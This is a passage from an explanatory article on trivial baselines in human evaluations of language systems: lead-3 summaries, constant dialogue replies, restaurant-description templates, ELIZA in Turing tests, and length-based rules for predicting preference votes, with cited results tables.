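| Office meetings | 2.0 | 6.1 |

On news, the learned systems scored 5% to 11% higher than the lead baseline, which is the opening of the text. The best system scored nearly twice as high as the lead on medical articles and three times as high on meetings, where the opening seldom includes the decisions.

The learned systems had also mostly learned to pick sentences from the start of a news article. When Kedzie and colleagues removed all nouns from the input, one system's score fell from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 5.5 to 3.8 on meetings. A system that chooses sentences about equally well without the nouns is probably relying on sentence position.

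Even in news, the opening, or lead, isn't always a good summary. In *Combining Lexical and Syntactic Features for Detecting Content-dense Texts in News* (2017), people preferred the lead to an automatic summary 58.5% of the time. The researchers then scored how informative each lead was with a program and used the score to choose between the lead and the automatic summary. People preferred the combined system's choice 64% to 66% of the time. So despite its overall win rate, the lead did badly on some articles, probably because some reporters open with an anecdote.

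How people write the references matters too. XSum is a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and 83% of the word pairs in those summaries don't occur in the article, compared with just over half in CNN/Daily Mail. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) reports a ROUGE-1 score of 16.3 on XSum for using the first sentence of each article as the summary, and 38.8 for its best system.

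ROUGE scores can't settle whether the lead is a good summary or merely resembles the reference, but human ratings can help. For *SummEval* (2020), three people who had written academic work on summarization rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These are the ratings for lead-3, the references and BART, one of the best models at the time:

| Criterion | Lead-3 | References | BART |
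|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.16 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.98 | 4.47 | 4.94 |
| Fluency | 4.94 | 4.79 | 4.90 |
| Relevance | 4.14 | 3.77 | 4.25 |

The experts rated lead-3 above the references on every criterion and about level with BART. They went back over their large disagreements in a second round and still preferred three copied sentences to the references, which often contained hyperlinks and teasers for other stories. Ziegler and colleagues had attributed lead-3's 2019 win over the same kind of references partly to raters taking a shortcut, but careful readers could have reached the same verdict, at least on news. The experts' ratings don't cover the Reddit posts, where lead-3 won by even more in 2019.

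### Learned systems that beat the lead

A good system can still beat a strong baseline. The ranking by Narayan, Cohen and Lapata also included their own system, REFRESH, which copies three sentences from a CNN article or four from a Daily Mail article. The lead baseline in that test copied the same number. People ranked REFRESH first 35% of the time, compared with 11% for the lead and 39% for the human-written highlights. They also answered 66% of the questions correctly from REFRESH's summaries, compared with 36% from the lead's.

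Both systems only copied sentences, so a preference for copied text can't explain why REFRESH won. Raters must have preferred the sentences it picked, either for their quality or for some other reason, such as their length. This win is therefore more informative than a win over references alone, although it rests on 20 articles and five people.

Liu and Lapata used the same 20 articles and questions a year later to test summarizers built on BERT, an early pretrained language model. One version selected sentences and the other wrote its own. Readers scored one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one, and these are the resulting percentages:

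| Source of the summary | CNN/Daily Mail | New York Times | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 42.5 | 36.2 | 9.2 |
| BERT, selecting sentences | 58.9 | 41.9 | not tested |
| BERT, writing its own | 56.1 | 41.8 | 57.5 |

Both versions significantly beat the lead in every test that included them. Three other learned systems that select sentences did no better than the lead, scoring between 37.8 and 42.2 on CNN/Daily Mail. Small gaps in this kind of test mean little, though, because the lead scored 36.3 on the same articles in 2018 and 42.5 in 2019.

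Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the questions from the references, assuming that the references contain the most important facts. A summary that covers other facts scores badly even if those facts matter more to a reader. The assumption is doubtful for at least one of the datasets, because the CNN/Daily Mail references received low ratings in SummEval.

Liu and Lapata also ran a preference test, in which raters read the article and two summaries and picked the better one for informativeness, fluency and succinctness. A system's score, from −1 to 1, was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On CNN/Daily Mail, the BERT system that writes its own summaries scored 0.17 and the reference summaries scored 0.22.

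They left the lead out of this test because they wanted to check whether systems that write new sentences produce ungrammatical ones, and copying doesn't carry that risk. But the paper then says that participants "overwhelmingly prefer" the new model to the comparison systems under both methods. For the lead, the only evidence is that people could answer fewer questions from it. We don't know whether they would rather have read the BERT summary or the lead's three copied sentences.

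### Baselines for chat models

Copying is rarely a sensible answer to a chatbot request, because someone who asks for a birthday poem or an explanation of inflation has not supplied a text that contains one. Lead-k still makes sense for summaries. For questions that come with documents, a natural equivalent is to copy the passage that a search engine ranks highest.

Researchers often leave such baselines out. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with supporting documents, includes a human evaluation of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and reference answers, partly to verify that the references were good. Three annotators judged each of 152 tasks with the relevant passages in front of them, and they strongly preferred the references. Including a copied passage as one of the answers would have made that check more convincing. If the copied passage had also beaten the models, the annotators might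 have been rewarding closeness to the source.

For requests without a source text, the best substitute for random-k is probably the same model's answer to a different request. It has the right tone, layout and typical length, but it is useless to the person who asked. A rater who reads the request will almost never choose it, so its win rate mostly measures attention. A rater who guesses without reading will choose it about half the time, so if it wins 10% of comparisons, raters were probably guessing in about 20% of them. This baseline reveals little about raters who read but favor a confident tone.

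A baseline that gives the same answer to every request is harder to beat on some kinds of request than on others. "It depends on your circumstances, so you may want to ask a professional" fails when the user wants a birthday poem, but it might beat a detailed legal answer that contains a mistake. An average over all requests would hide this difference, so it makes sense to report the baseline's win rate separately for each kind.

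Modern chat models seldom write nonsense, so raters mostly compare two relevant, fluent answers. The shortcuts that matter in these comparisons are subtler, such as judging by length or layout, and padded or reformatted answers are the best baselines for detecting them. These baselines also stay useful as models improve, because they can be made by editing a current model's output, whereas a fixed template becomes easier to beat.

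Some recent evaluations include a trivial baseline. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted with a human and a machine and chose which one was human. The machines included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which people took for the human 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time when it had no instructions to adopt a persona. Participants judged who was human rather than whose answers were better, but they voted on ELIZA just as they did on the other machines.

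Trivial baselines take less work to evaluate when people choose from a fixed set of options. *InterSocialBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict which action people want a companion robot to take in a given situation. One of its baselines ignores the current situation and ranks the possible actions by how often people preferred them in other situations. This is effectively a constant baseline, and it needs no new votes because people have already judged every action. Rankings based on GPT-5.6-sol's choices and rankings based on the pooled choices of seven models both matched people's preferences better than this baseline did, so the models were using the situation and not just picking generally popular actions. An open-ended chatbot evaluation can't reuse votes this way, because nobody has voted on the constant answer until the researcher enters it.

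When a claim is about a method rather than a whole system, the baseline can be the same model without the method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a sampler uses those probabilities to pick one. Basic sampling uses the probabilities as they are, while top-p and min-p first discard unlikely words. The researchers who proposed min-p in 2024 reported human ratings for min-p and top-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports that people had also rated basic sampling, and that the 2024 paper left out those ratings, a third of the total, without explanation. After the critics raised the issue, the min-p researchers added the ratings to a results table but did not update their conclusions to match. Committing to a baseline in writing before collecting any ratings makes it harder to drop it later.

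## Template, constant and rule-based answers

Lead-k needs a source text to copy. For tasks without one, researchers have had human raters compare neural networks with a fixed reply, fill-in-the-blank templates, and ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The fixed reply did moderately well on one of two criteria, some of the templates did well overall, and ELIZA did about as well as several much newer models.

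### A constant reply in a dialogue challenge

The Dialog System Technology Challenges are competitions for research groups that build dialogue systems. In one task of the seventh (DSTC7), a system read a Reddit conversation about a web page, along with text from the page, and wrote the next comment. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) explains that earlier systems had mostly learned to chat, and that the organizers wanted replies with some substance.

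Seven teams submitted 26 systems, and the organizers added three baselines. The constant baseline answered every comment with "I don't know what you mean." The random baseline picked a comment from the training data, written by a real person in another conversation. The supervised baseline was a simple sequence-to-sequence network that wrote a reply from the conversation and ignored the web page. For comparison, the organizers set aside one real reply to each conversation.

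Three crowd workers rated each reply in a sample of 1,000 conversations, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They saw the two preceding comments when rating whether the reply was relevant and appropriate, and an excerpt from the web page when rating whether it was interesting and informative. They scored each reply separately, so the results are average scores, not win rates. The table combines figures from Yoshino and colleagues with the official results in Ruan, Ling and colleagues (2019), *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation*, a paper by one of the teams.

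| Source of the reply | Relevance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 2.60 | 2.32 |
| Random baseline | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Sequence-to-sequence baseline | 2.91 | 2.68 |
| Third-ranked submission | 2.82 | 2.57 |
| Best submission | 2.99 | 2.87 |
| Human | 3.61 | 3.49 |

The sequence-to-sequence baseline beat the constant on both criteria, by margins much too large to be due to chance. The constant's results therefore did not reflect badly on the learned systems, unlike those of lead-3 in 2019, but they did reveal something about the relevance question.

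The constant reply, "I don't know what you mean", scored 0.28 points higher for relevance than the random comments, although neither takes account of the conversation. This is probably because a comment from another conversation usually mentions the wrong topic, while the constant reply mentions none. Raters seem to have given a reply some credit for relevance if nothing in it clashed with what came before.

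Random comments scored 2.32, so that is a more realistic zero point for this scale than 1. Measured from there, the best submission gained 0.67 points for relevance, and the constant answer, a single sentence, gained about two fifths as much. For interest, the best submission gained 0.52 points and the constant answer gained nothing.

Without the second question, the organizers would have known only that an evasive reply came fairly close to the best system. A single overall score would also have hidden the problem. The organizers' combined score, the average of the two criteria, was 2.46 for the constant reply and 2.34 for the random comments, so the constant reply looks slightly better overall even though its entire advantage came from relevance. Asking raters only which reply is better has the same drawback.

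The raters may have judged relevance carefully. Reddit comments can be confusing, and a rater who sees only two of them may find it appropriate to ask what the writer means. Agreement among the raters was only fair, at 0.39 for relevance and 0.38 for interest on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The organizers tested only one sentence, and a more engaged one, such as "That's interesting, but I'm not sure it's true", might have done better on both criteria.

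Ruan and colleagues tried to avoid dull replies with a system that found similar conversations in the training data and returned comments people had made there. Its output was the most varied of all the submissions. Of the words it produced, 10.8% were distinct, compared with 1.4% for the sequence-to-sequence baseline and 16.7% for people. Raters nevertheless found the baseline's replies more relevant and more interesting than the system's human-written ones.

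The organizers had included the constant mainly because of automatic metrics. It outscored the learned systems on BLEU, which measures the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in the references. With five human replies to each conversation as references, the constant scored 2.87 out of 100. No submission reached 2, and the human replies scored 3.13.

Yoshino and colleagues trace this to the number of references. Among five Reddit replies, at least one is often evasive, and BLEU gives full credit for matching any one of them. When the organizers used a single reference, almost all the systems beat the constant, so they adopted the single-reference version. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences, didn't have the problem even with five references. The constant scored 0.18 on it and the best system scored 2.5.

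Raters scored the constant answer below the learned systems in the table, but it scored above every submission on five-reference BLEU. The same baseline can thus test both raters and metrics. Researchers have also tried constant answers on judge models, the language models that replace human raters in some evaluations.

### Templates that held their own

A template does more of the task than a constant reply. A template for a restaurant guide might read "[Name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area]", and a script fills in the blanks. In 2017, two competitions compared such scripts with neural networks.

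In the E2E NLG (end-to-end natural language generation) Challenge, systems had to describe places to eat and drink from a list of up to eight facts, for example that The Wrestlers is cheap and has a low customer rating. The organizers had paid crowd workers to write about 50,000 descriptions, most of which teams could use for training.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compares 20 of the submitted systems and the organizers' neural baseline, TGen. In the human evaluation, which cost $314, crowd workers ranked five systems' descriptions of the same place, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded ten pairwise comparisons. The TrueSkill algorithm then estimated each system's strength, updating its estimate after every comparison and by more when the result was surprising.

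Raters ranked the descriptions separately for quality and naturalness. For quality, they saw the list of facts and judged grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors". For naturalness, they saw only the descriptions and judged whether a native speaker could have written them.

The table gives the ranks of nine systems out of 21. The automatic rank is based on the average of five metrics of overlap with human-written descriptions. In the human rankings, a range such as 2–4 means the system ranked 2nd to 4th in at least 95% of 200 repeated calculations. The last column is the share of descriptions that contained all the facts and no others, according to a script that searched for typical wordings.

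| System | Type | Automatic rank | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural, checks its output for missing facts | 2 | 1 | 2–3 | 91% |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 14 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% |
| DANGNT | Hand-written rules | 11 | 3–5 | 5–8 | 88% |
| TGen | Neural, checks its output for missing facts | 1 | 3–6 | 4–8 | 79% |
| FORGe1 | Hand-written grammar | 21 | 10–14 | 18–19 | 92% |
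| TR2 | Templates taken from the training data | 20 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 66% |
| FORGe3 | Templates taken from the training data | 18 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 41% |
| Chen | Neural, no check | 17 | 20–21 | 2–4 | 11% |
| Sheff2 | Neural, no check | 19 | 20–21 | 1 | 5% |

All five systems built on templates or rules did better on human ratings of quality than on automatic metrics. TUDA ranked 14th on the metrics but between second and fourth with human raters, and only Slug was clearly ahead of it. In the shorter *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) conclude that rule-based systems can't beat learned ones on automatic metrics but often match or beat them in human evaluations.

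The metrics favored the neural networks because they had learned the crowd workers' most common phrases, which raises the overlap with other descriptions by the same crowd. A template writer picks one wording, which may be good even if few of the crowd workers used it. Across all the systems, the automatic scores correlated only weakly with the human judgments, below 0.2.

There is less reason to doubt TUDA's quality rank than lead-3's win in 2019. The task was to put a short list of facts into words, which a good template does. TUDA used hand-written templates to express the facts in the input, and the script found no missing or invented facts in its descriptions. The neural networks often dropped facts and sometimes invented them. For a coffee shop called Clowns, near All Bar One, with a rating of 3 out of 5, Sheff2 produced "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." One rater scored this 20 and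 gave 100 to two complete and correct descriptions.

The script's results make TUDA look somewhat better than it is, because a system with few wordings is easy to check by searching for them. Crowd workers who checked the descriptions found 74% of TUDA's to be complete and correct. But no system scored higher, and Sheff2 and Chen scored only 26% and 27%. The crowd workers' answers are also noisy, since the organizers didn't verify them.

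Correct facts were not enough for a high rank. FORGe1 was nearly as complete as TUDA but read less smoothly, and raters put it in the middle for quality and near the bottom for naturalness. Not all template systems get the facts right. FORGe3 and TR2 took their templates from the crowd workers' descriptions, which sometimes left facts out. The script found that many of the two systems' own descriptions omitted facts and some contained invented ones.

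Raters who saw the source facts ranked Sheff2 in one of the last two places, while those who didn't ranked it first. Its short, plain sentences read as if a native speaker had written them, and raters without the list of facts couldn't tell that any were missing. A preference evaluation that hides the source would have rewarded the system for leaving facts out.

Length could be another explanation. TUDA's descriptions were the longest, at 31 words on average, and those from the two systems ranked lowest for quality were the shortest, at 16 and 17. But Slug won with about 24 words, roughly the length of the human descriptions, and TR2 ranked low with 27. Careful raters would probably produce some connection between length and rank anyway, because leaving out facts makes a description both shorter and worse.

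The rankings also didn't reflect TUDA's main weakness, its small vocabulary. Excluding restaurant names, its 630 descriptions used only 57 different words, compared with 542 in an equally large set of human descriptions. A rater who compares five descriptions of one restaurant can't notice the repetition that someone reading about ten restaurants in a row would.

Not all of these systems count as trivial baselines. FORGe1 applies a linguistic theory through several stages of grammar rules, which are too complex to state in a sentence. TUDA is closer to trivial, and Dušek and colleagues describe it as low-effort. It undermines any claim that describing restaurants from eight facts requires a neural network, but it provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can list the possible inputs in advance.

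The inputs in the other competition, the WebNLG Challenge, were more varied. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as turning sets of RDF triples into text. An RDF triple is a fact in three parts, such as a person, the property "place of birth" and a city. Nine systems took part, and learned systems had most of the best automatic scores. But raters ranked UPF-FORGe, a system of templates and grammar rules, first of the nine for quality, according to *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues, 2021). That paper's wording leaves it unclear whether UPF-FORGe also beat the organizers' baseline.

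Mahlaza and colleagues then tested whether dropped and invented facts explain low ratings. Crowd workers rated short biographies from 1 to 5, about 70 each from templates, a neural network and human writers. The templates scored 3.74 for quality, the neural network 3.64 and the human writers 3.54. For 34 of the 66 people who had all three versions, the template version scored highest or tied for highest in quality.

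The study found no significant association between dropped or invented facts and low ratings of the neural network's texts. But the raters apparently judged the biographies without the underlying data, so they could not have noticed that a fact was missing. The result therefore may not contradict the explanation that templates win because they are accurate. The E2E quality raters, by contrast, could see the facts.

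The raters in this study may also have read carelessly. One of the neural network's texts says that the archaeologist Wilhelm Dörpfeld "was a Germany Architect of Barmen and a member of the." It averaged 3.8 for quality, while the template's version, whose worst fault was "a Architect", averaged 3.6. Of the 50 participants, 21 failed a check that told them which answers to select. The researchers excluded their ratings, but such a high failure rate raises doubts about the remaining ratings too. The templates' narrow lead in this study is therefore much weaker evidence than TUDA's quality rank.

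### ELIZA in the Turing test

ELIZA combines templates with simple pattern matching. In its best-known script, DOCTOR, it plays a psychotherapist. If a user mentions their mother, it may reply by asking to hear more about the family. It has no knowledge of the world or model of the conversation beyond these patterns. Even so, some of its first users attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

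Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego have used ELIZA as a baseline in three Turing tests. In a Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden witness and decides whether the witness is a human or a machine. Each conversation in these tests lasted up to five minutes.

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) recruited volunteers through social media to take part in a Turing test on a public website. Their 2024 study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, was a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants. In both studies, the interrogator talked to one witness. In the 2025 study *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the interrogator talked to a human and a machine at the same time and decided which was human.

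The table shows how often interrogators took each kind of witness for a human. The 2023 ranges cover different prompts, which are the written instructions given to the model on how to behave. A persona is a character described in the prompt for the model to play.

| Witness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5–20% | 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 6–50% | 54% | not tested |
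| GPT-4o, no persona | not tested | not tested | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | not tested | not tested | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | not tested | not tested | 38% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | not tested | not tested | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | not tested | not tested | 73% |
| Human | 66% | 67% | depends on the opponent |

In 2023, ELIZA scored higher than GPT-3.5 with every prompt and GPT-4 with several. ELIZA's 22% came from 171 games and GPT-3.5's best result, 20%, from 79, so gaps this small could easily be chance. The weakest prompts had even fewer games, because the website assigned the more successful witnesses more often. Still, it is surprising that a large language model with a poor prompt did not easily beat a program from the 1960s.

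Jones and Bergen explain most fully in the 2024 paper why they included ELIZA. A machine can do well in a Turing test because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators are credulous, and its score doesn't show which. If interrogators recognize ELIZA as a machine but fail to recognize GPT-4, credulity alone can't explain GPT-4's score. The same reasoning applies to a trivial baseline in a preference evaluation.

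The ELIZA baseline also helps detect random guessing. GPT-4 passed the 2024 test because interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. Bored interrogators clicking at random would have produced the same result, but they would also have judged ELIZA human about half the time, and the actual rate was only 22%.

In the 2025 design, ELIZA's 23% gives a rough limit on the amount of guessing. If every interrogator either recognized ELIZA or guessed at random, 46% of them were guessing. Any interrogator who chose ELIZA for a reason would lower that estimate, so 46% is close to a worst case. Guessing pulls every result toward 50%, so it can't have produced GPT-4.5's 73%. If 46% of GPT-4.5's interrogators had also guessed, the others would have had to choose it over a real person in 93% of games.

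Using the same baseline in several studies makes them easier to compare. The rate at which GPT-3.5 was judged human rose from at most 20% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, when it had a revised version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4. ELIZA stayed at 22%, which suggests that the rise was not due to the paid participants being more credulous than the volunteers. The better prompt or a newer version of GPT-3.5 is a more plausible cause. ELIZA's 23% in 2025 is less comparable, because those interrogators had to call exactly one of the two witnesses human, while the earlier ones could call every witness a machine.

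The 2025 study also used ELIZA as a baseline. With the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words, both LLaMa and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA among students and among paid participants. Without the persona, LLaMa did significantly better only among paid participants, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did so in either group. A claim that GPT-4.5 passes for human therefore depends heavily on the persona.

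Unlike most voters in preference evaluations, the interrogators gave reasons for their choices. Some chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." In 2023, some thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. These interrogators were paying attention, but their expectations of how machines talk were wrong for ELIZA. This makes ELIZA a less straightforward check on credulity, because its 22% or 23% also reflects guessing and mistaken expectations, and only the recorded reasons can separate the three.

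Asking people which witness is human can produce the opposite result from asking which is better. In 2025, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the reasons that most often led interrogators to the right verdict, but in a preference evaluation it would normally lose a system votes. The persona prompt told the models not to show wide knowledge, which helped them pass for human but would make them worse at answering questions. So the similar scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o don't mean that people found them equally good to talk to, and a user who wanted help with a letter would almost certainly choose GPT-4o.

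## Length and formatting as baselines

The choice rule "the longer answer wins" can be tested on existing votes, whereas Lead-3, the restaurant templates and ELIZA all needed new ones. On some datasets the rule predicts the votes almost as well as a model trained to predict them, and on others it is barely better than chance. Rules about formatting, such as "the answer with more bullet points wins", work the same way.

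### Scoring the longer-answer rule

The length baseline predicts that the rater chose the answer with more words or tokens, and its accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. If the answers are equally long, the prediction counts as half correct. Researchers should use separate data to choose between "longer wins" and "shorter wins", because testing both on the same votes and reporting the better one guarantees a score of at least 50%.

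Small samples can mislead about whether people prefer longer replies. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a small program could tell from a language model's internal activity which of two replies a person had preferred. The votes came from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. In an earlier version of the study, Kirin found that the rejected replies in 500 pairs were longer on average. On the full set of 8,552 test pairs, people preferred the longer reply 52.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.9% to 53.9%).

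People often disagree about which answer is better, so no predictor can get close to 100% accuracy. A rule's 60% should instead be compared with the accuracy of a learned predictor and of a second rater who judged the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues made both comparisons, using pairs in which the same model had written both summaries so that a rule couldn't succeed just by recognizing the better system. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with a rater's choice.

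| Predictor | News summaries | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The longer summary wins | 62.4% | 56.9% |
| The summary that copies more wins | 49.6% | 56.4% |
| The summary with the higher ROUGE score wins | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| Larger reward model | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| Another rater | 66.9% | 70.8% |

On news, the length rule's accuracy is about three quarters of the way from chance to that of another rater. That rater's accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the data don't establish that a second person predicts the votes better than length does. The paper's main text gives the smaller reward model's accuracy as 62.4%, but the appendix table lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length.

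The reward model was trained only on Reddit summaries, which put it at a disadvantage on news. On Reddit summaries, it beat the length rule by 13 points. The rule also did worse on Reddit than on news, probably because the Reddit summaries differed less in length. The dataset included only posts whose reference summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, and the summarization models learned to stay in that range.

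Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters in the 2019 experiment chose whichever summary copied more. In the 2020 news data, that rule predicts raters' choices no better than chance. This doesn't rule out the suspicion about the 2019 raters, because the 2020 raters had more training and closer supervision. Two summaries by the same model may also copy about equally often, in which case the rule could barely distinguish them.

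### From near chance to 87%

Experts can favor longer answers too. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare paragraph-length answers by Reddit users and GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices in writing. On 129 pairs, they chose the longer answer 68% of the time. A version of GPT-3 trained on human votes predicted 69% of their choices, a smaller trained model predicted 67%, and none of the eight other automatic metrics exceeded 63%. Two experts agreed with each other 80% of the time.

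With 129 pairs, one percentage point is about one pair, so the ranking of the top three means little. The trained models had also learned from non-experts' votes in the WebGPT project. Xu and colleagues tested the same predictors on votes from that project and from a 2021 study by Krishna and colleagues. The table adds Kirin's result for comparison, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best predictor trained on human votes.

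| Votes | Pairs | Longer answer | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, answers by people and GPT-3 | 129 | 68% | 69% |
| WebGPT, a person's answer against a model's | 637 | 52% | 62% |
| WebGPT, two model answers | 1,923 | 57% | 61% |
| 2021 study, a person's answer against a model's | 419 | 61% | 60% |
| 2021 study, two model answers | 370 | 48% | 62% |
| HH-RLHF, two model replies | 8,552 | 53% | 65% |

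The trained predictors are more consistent than the length rule, whose accuracy ranges from slightly below chance to almost as good as the best alternative. How well the length rule works also depends on what raters are asked. When WebGPT raters compared a person's answer with a model's and judged which was more coherent, rather than which was better overall, they chose the shorter one 62% of the time.

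Raters may care about length even when the length rule's accuracy is near 50%, because opposite preferences could cancel out. In HH-RLHF, some users want help and others try to get harmful instructions. A detailed reply may be best for the first group and a short refusal for the second. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analyzed the same dataset and found that features such as length have weak effects on their own but influence preferences in combination. Computing the rule's accuracy separately for each kind of request would show whether opposite length preferences cancel out.

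For the benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026), 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of model answers in seven languages. When judging overall quality, they preferred the longer answer in 86.7% of comparisons in Hindi, 78.0% in French, 68.5% in Urdu, 63.9% in Yoruba, 60.9% in English, 58.4% in Spanish and 58.3% in Norwegian.

These data do not establish that Hindi speakers prefer long answers. The 200 Hindi pairs come from only 20 requests, and one annotator judged each pair. With 15 annotators for seven languages, a few people's taste could determine the result for a language. Answer length also differed by model. GPT-4o-mini's Hindi answers averaged 298 words, while those of the Mistral and Claude models averaged about 120 and 125. If annotators preferred GPT-4o-mini's Hindi for reasons other than length, the length rule would still look accurate.

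The length rule does well when people prefer the system that writes more, and whether they do can change from one language to the next, even with the same models. A large gap in length isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini's Norwegian answers averaged 395 words and Claude's 137, yet the rule reached only 58.3%.

Ties also explain some of the spread. Annotators rated a third of the Urdu pairs as ties on overall quality, but only 2% of the Hindi pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues adjust their shares for ties, apparently by counting each tie as half. If so, leaving ties out would raise the Urdu figure from 68.5% to about 78%.

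The rule's accuracy depends on the raters, instructions, requests and systems, and it varies so much that a researcher can't use a figure from someone else's dataset as a standard correction for length. The company in the email example has to measure the rule's accuracy on its own votes.

### Training a model on length alone

A system trained on votes that favor longer responses may win more comparisons after learning only to write longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula that measures only length.

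They began with a supervised version of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, and tuned it in two ways. One was standard human-feedback training with a reward model. The other, length-only training, kept the tuning algorithm but scored each answer as follows:

score = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length in tokens, set to 156 for the WebGPT questions. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The score does not depend on the question or on what the answer says. As in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, training penalized the model for moving far from its starting point.

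The comparison used three datasets. WebGPT contains human votes on answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD's preferences come from a language model that wrote one good and one deliberately worse reply to each prompt. The table shows each system's win rate against the supervised model, with its average answer length in tokens in parentheses. The supervised model's answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack Exchange and 59 on RLCD.

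| System | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only training | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only training without the penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula that measures only length thus reproduced nearly all of the improvement from standard training, so a gain of about that size did not require the reward model. The length-only model serves as a baseline here, as lead-3 did in 2019.

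However, the judges in this test were 12 automated annotators that Singhal and colleagues built on OpenAI models. These annotators may themselves be biased toward longer answers, so the win rates don't measure what people would have chosen. The researchers also compared both tuned systems with the supervised model rather than with each other. A two-point difference on 500 questions could easily be chance, and a direct comparison might have revealed a difference that doesn't show up in these figures.

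Length alone does not explain the length-only model's wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave an average of 141 tokens and no improvement, while length-only training gave 118 tokens and a 56% win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is due to the penalty for departing from the starting model. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but the penalty discourages it because the starting model rarely produces repetitive text. The model may therefore have reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers, in which case rewarding length also improved the content.

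The WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of the human votes, compared with 55.7% for the longer-answer rule, but tuning made little use of whatever the model had learned besides length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length groups and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, these within-group increases accounted for 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. The within-group share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The 2% estimate is uncertain because the models before and after tuning rarely gave WebGPT answers of similar length, but the share was still only 15% for a more heavily penalized version whose answer lengths overlapped more.

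Systems can also learn something other than length from preference data. For Stack Exchange, the researchers removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The resulting system's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and beat the standard system's in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%.

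### Estimating the result at equal length

Length control estimates which system would win if the outputs were equally long. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, a standard method for modeling outcomes that have two possible values. For two systems, A and B, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each comparison, record the winner and the log ratio, log(length of A's text / length of B's text). The ratio is 0 when the texts are equally long, about 0.69 when A's is twice as long, and about −0.69 when it is half as long.
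2. Find the values of a and b that best fit the votes in the formula log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log ratio, where p is the probability that A wins. The value of b measures how strongly the votes follow length, and a measures A's advantage apart from length.
3. Set the log ratio to 0 and calculate p from what remains, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

With more than two systems, each gets its own strength, and a is the difference between the strengths of the two being compared.

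In the email example, A won 58 of the 90 decided comparisons, or 64%. It won 52 of the 66 in which its summary was longer, but only 6 of the 24 in which B's was longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the longer summary was always twice as long as the other.

When A's summary is longer, its odds of winning are 52 to 14, a log-odds of 1.31. When A's summary is shorter, the odds are 6 to 18, a log-odds of −1.10. Equal length lies halfway between the two cases, so a is the midpoint of the two log-odds, 0.11, which corresponds to a 53% chance of winning. Adjusting for length removes most of A's lead, because A wrote the longer summary nearly three times as often as B and the longer summary usually won.

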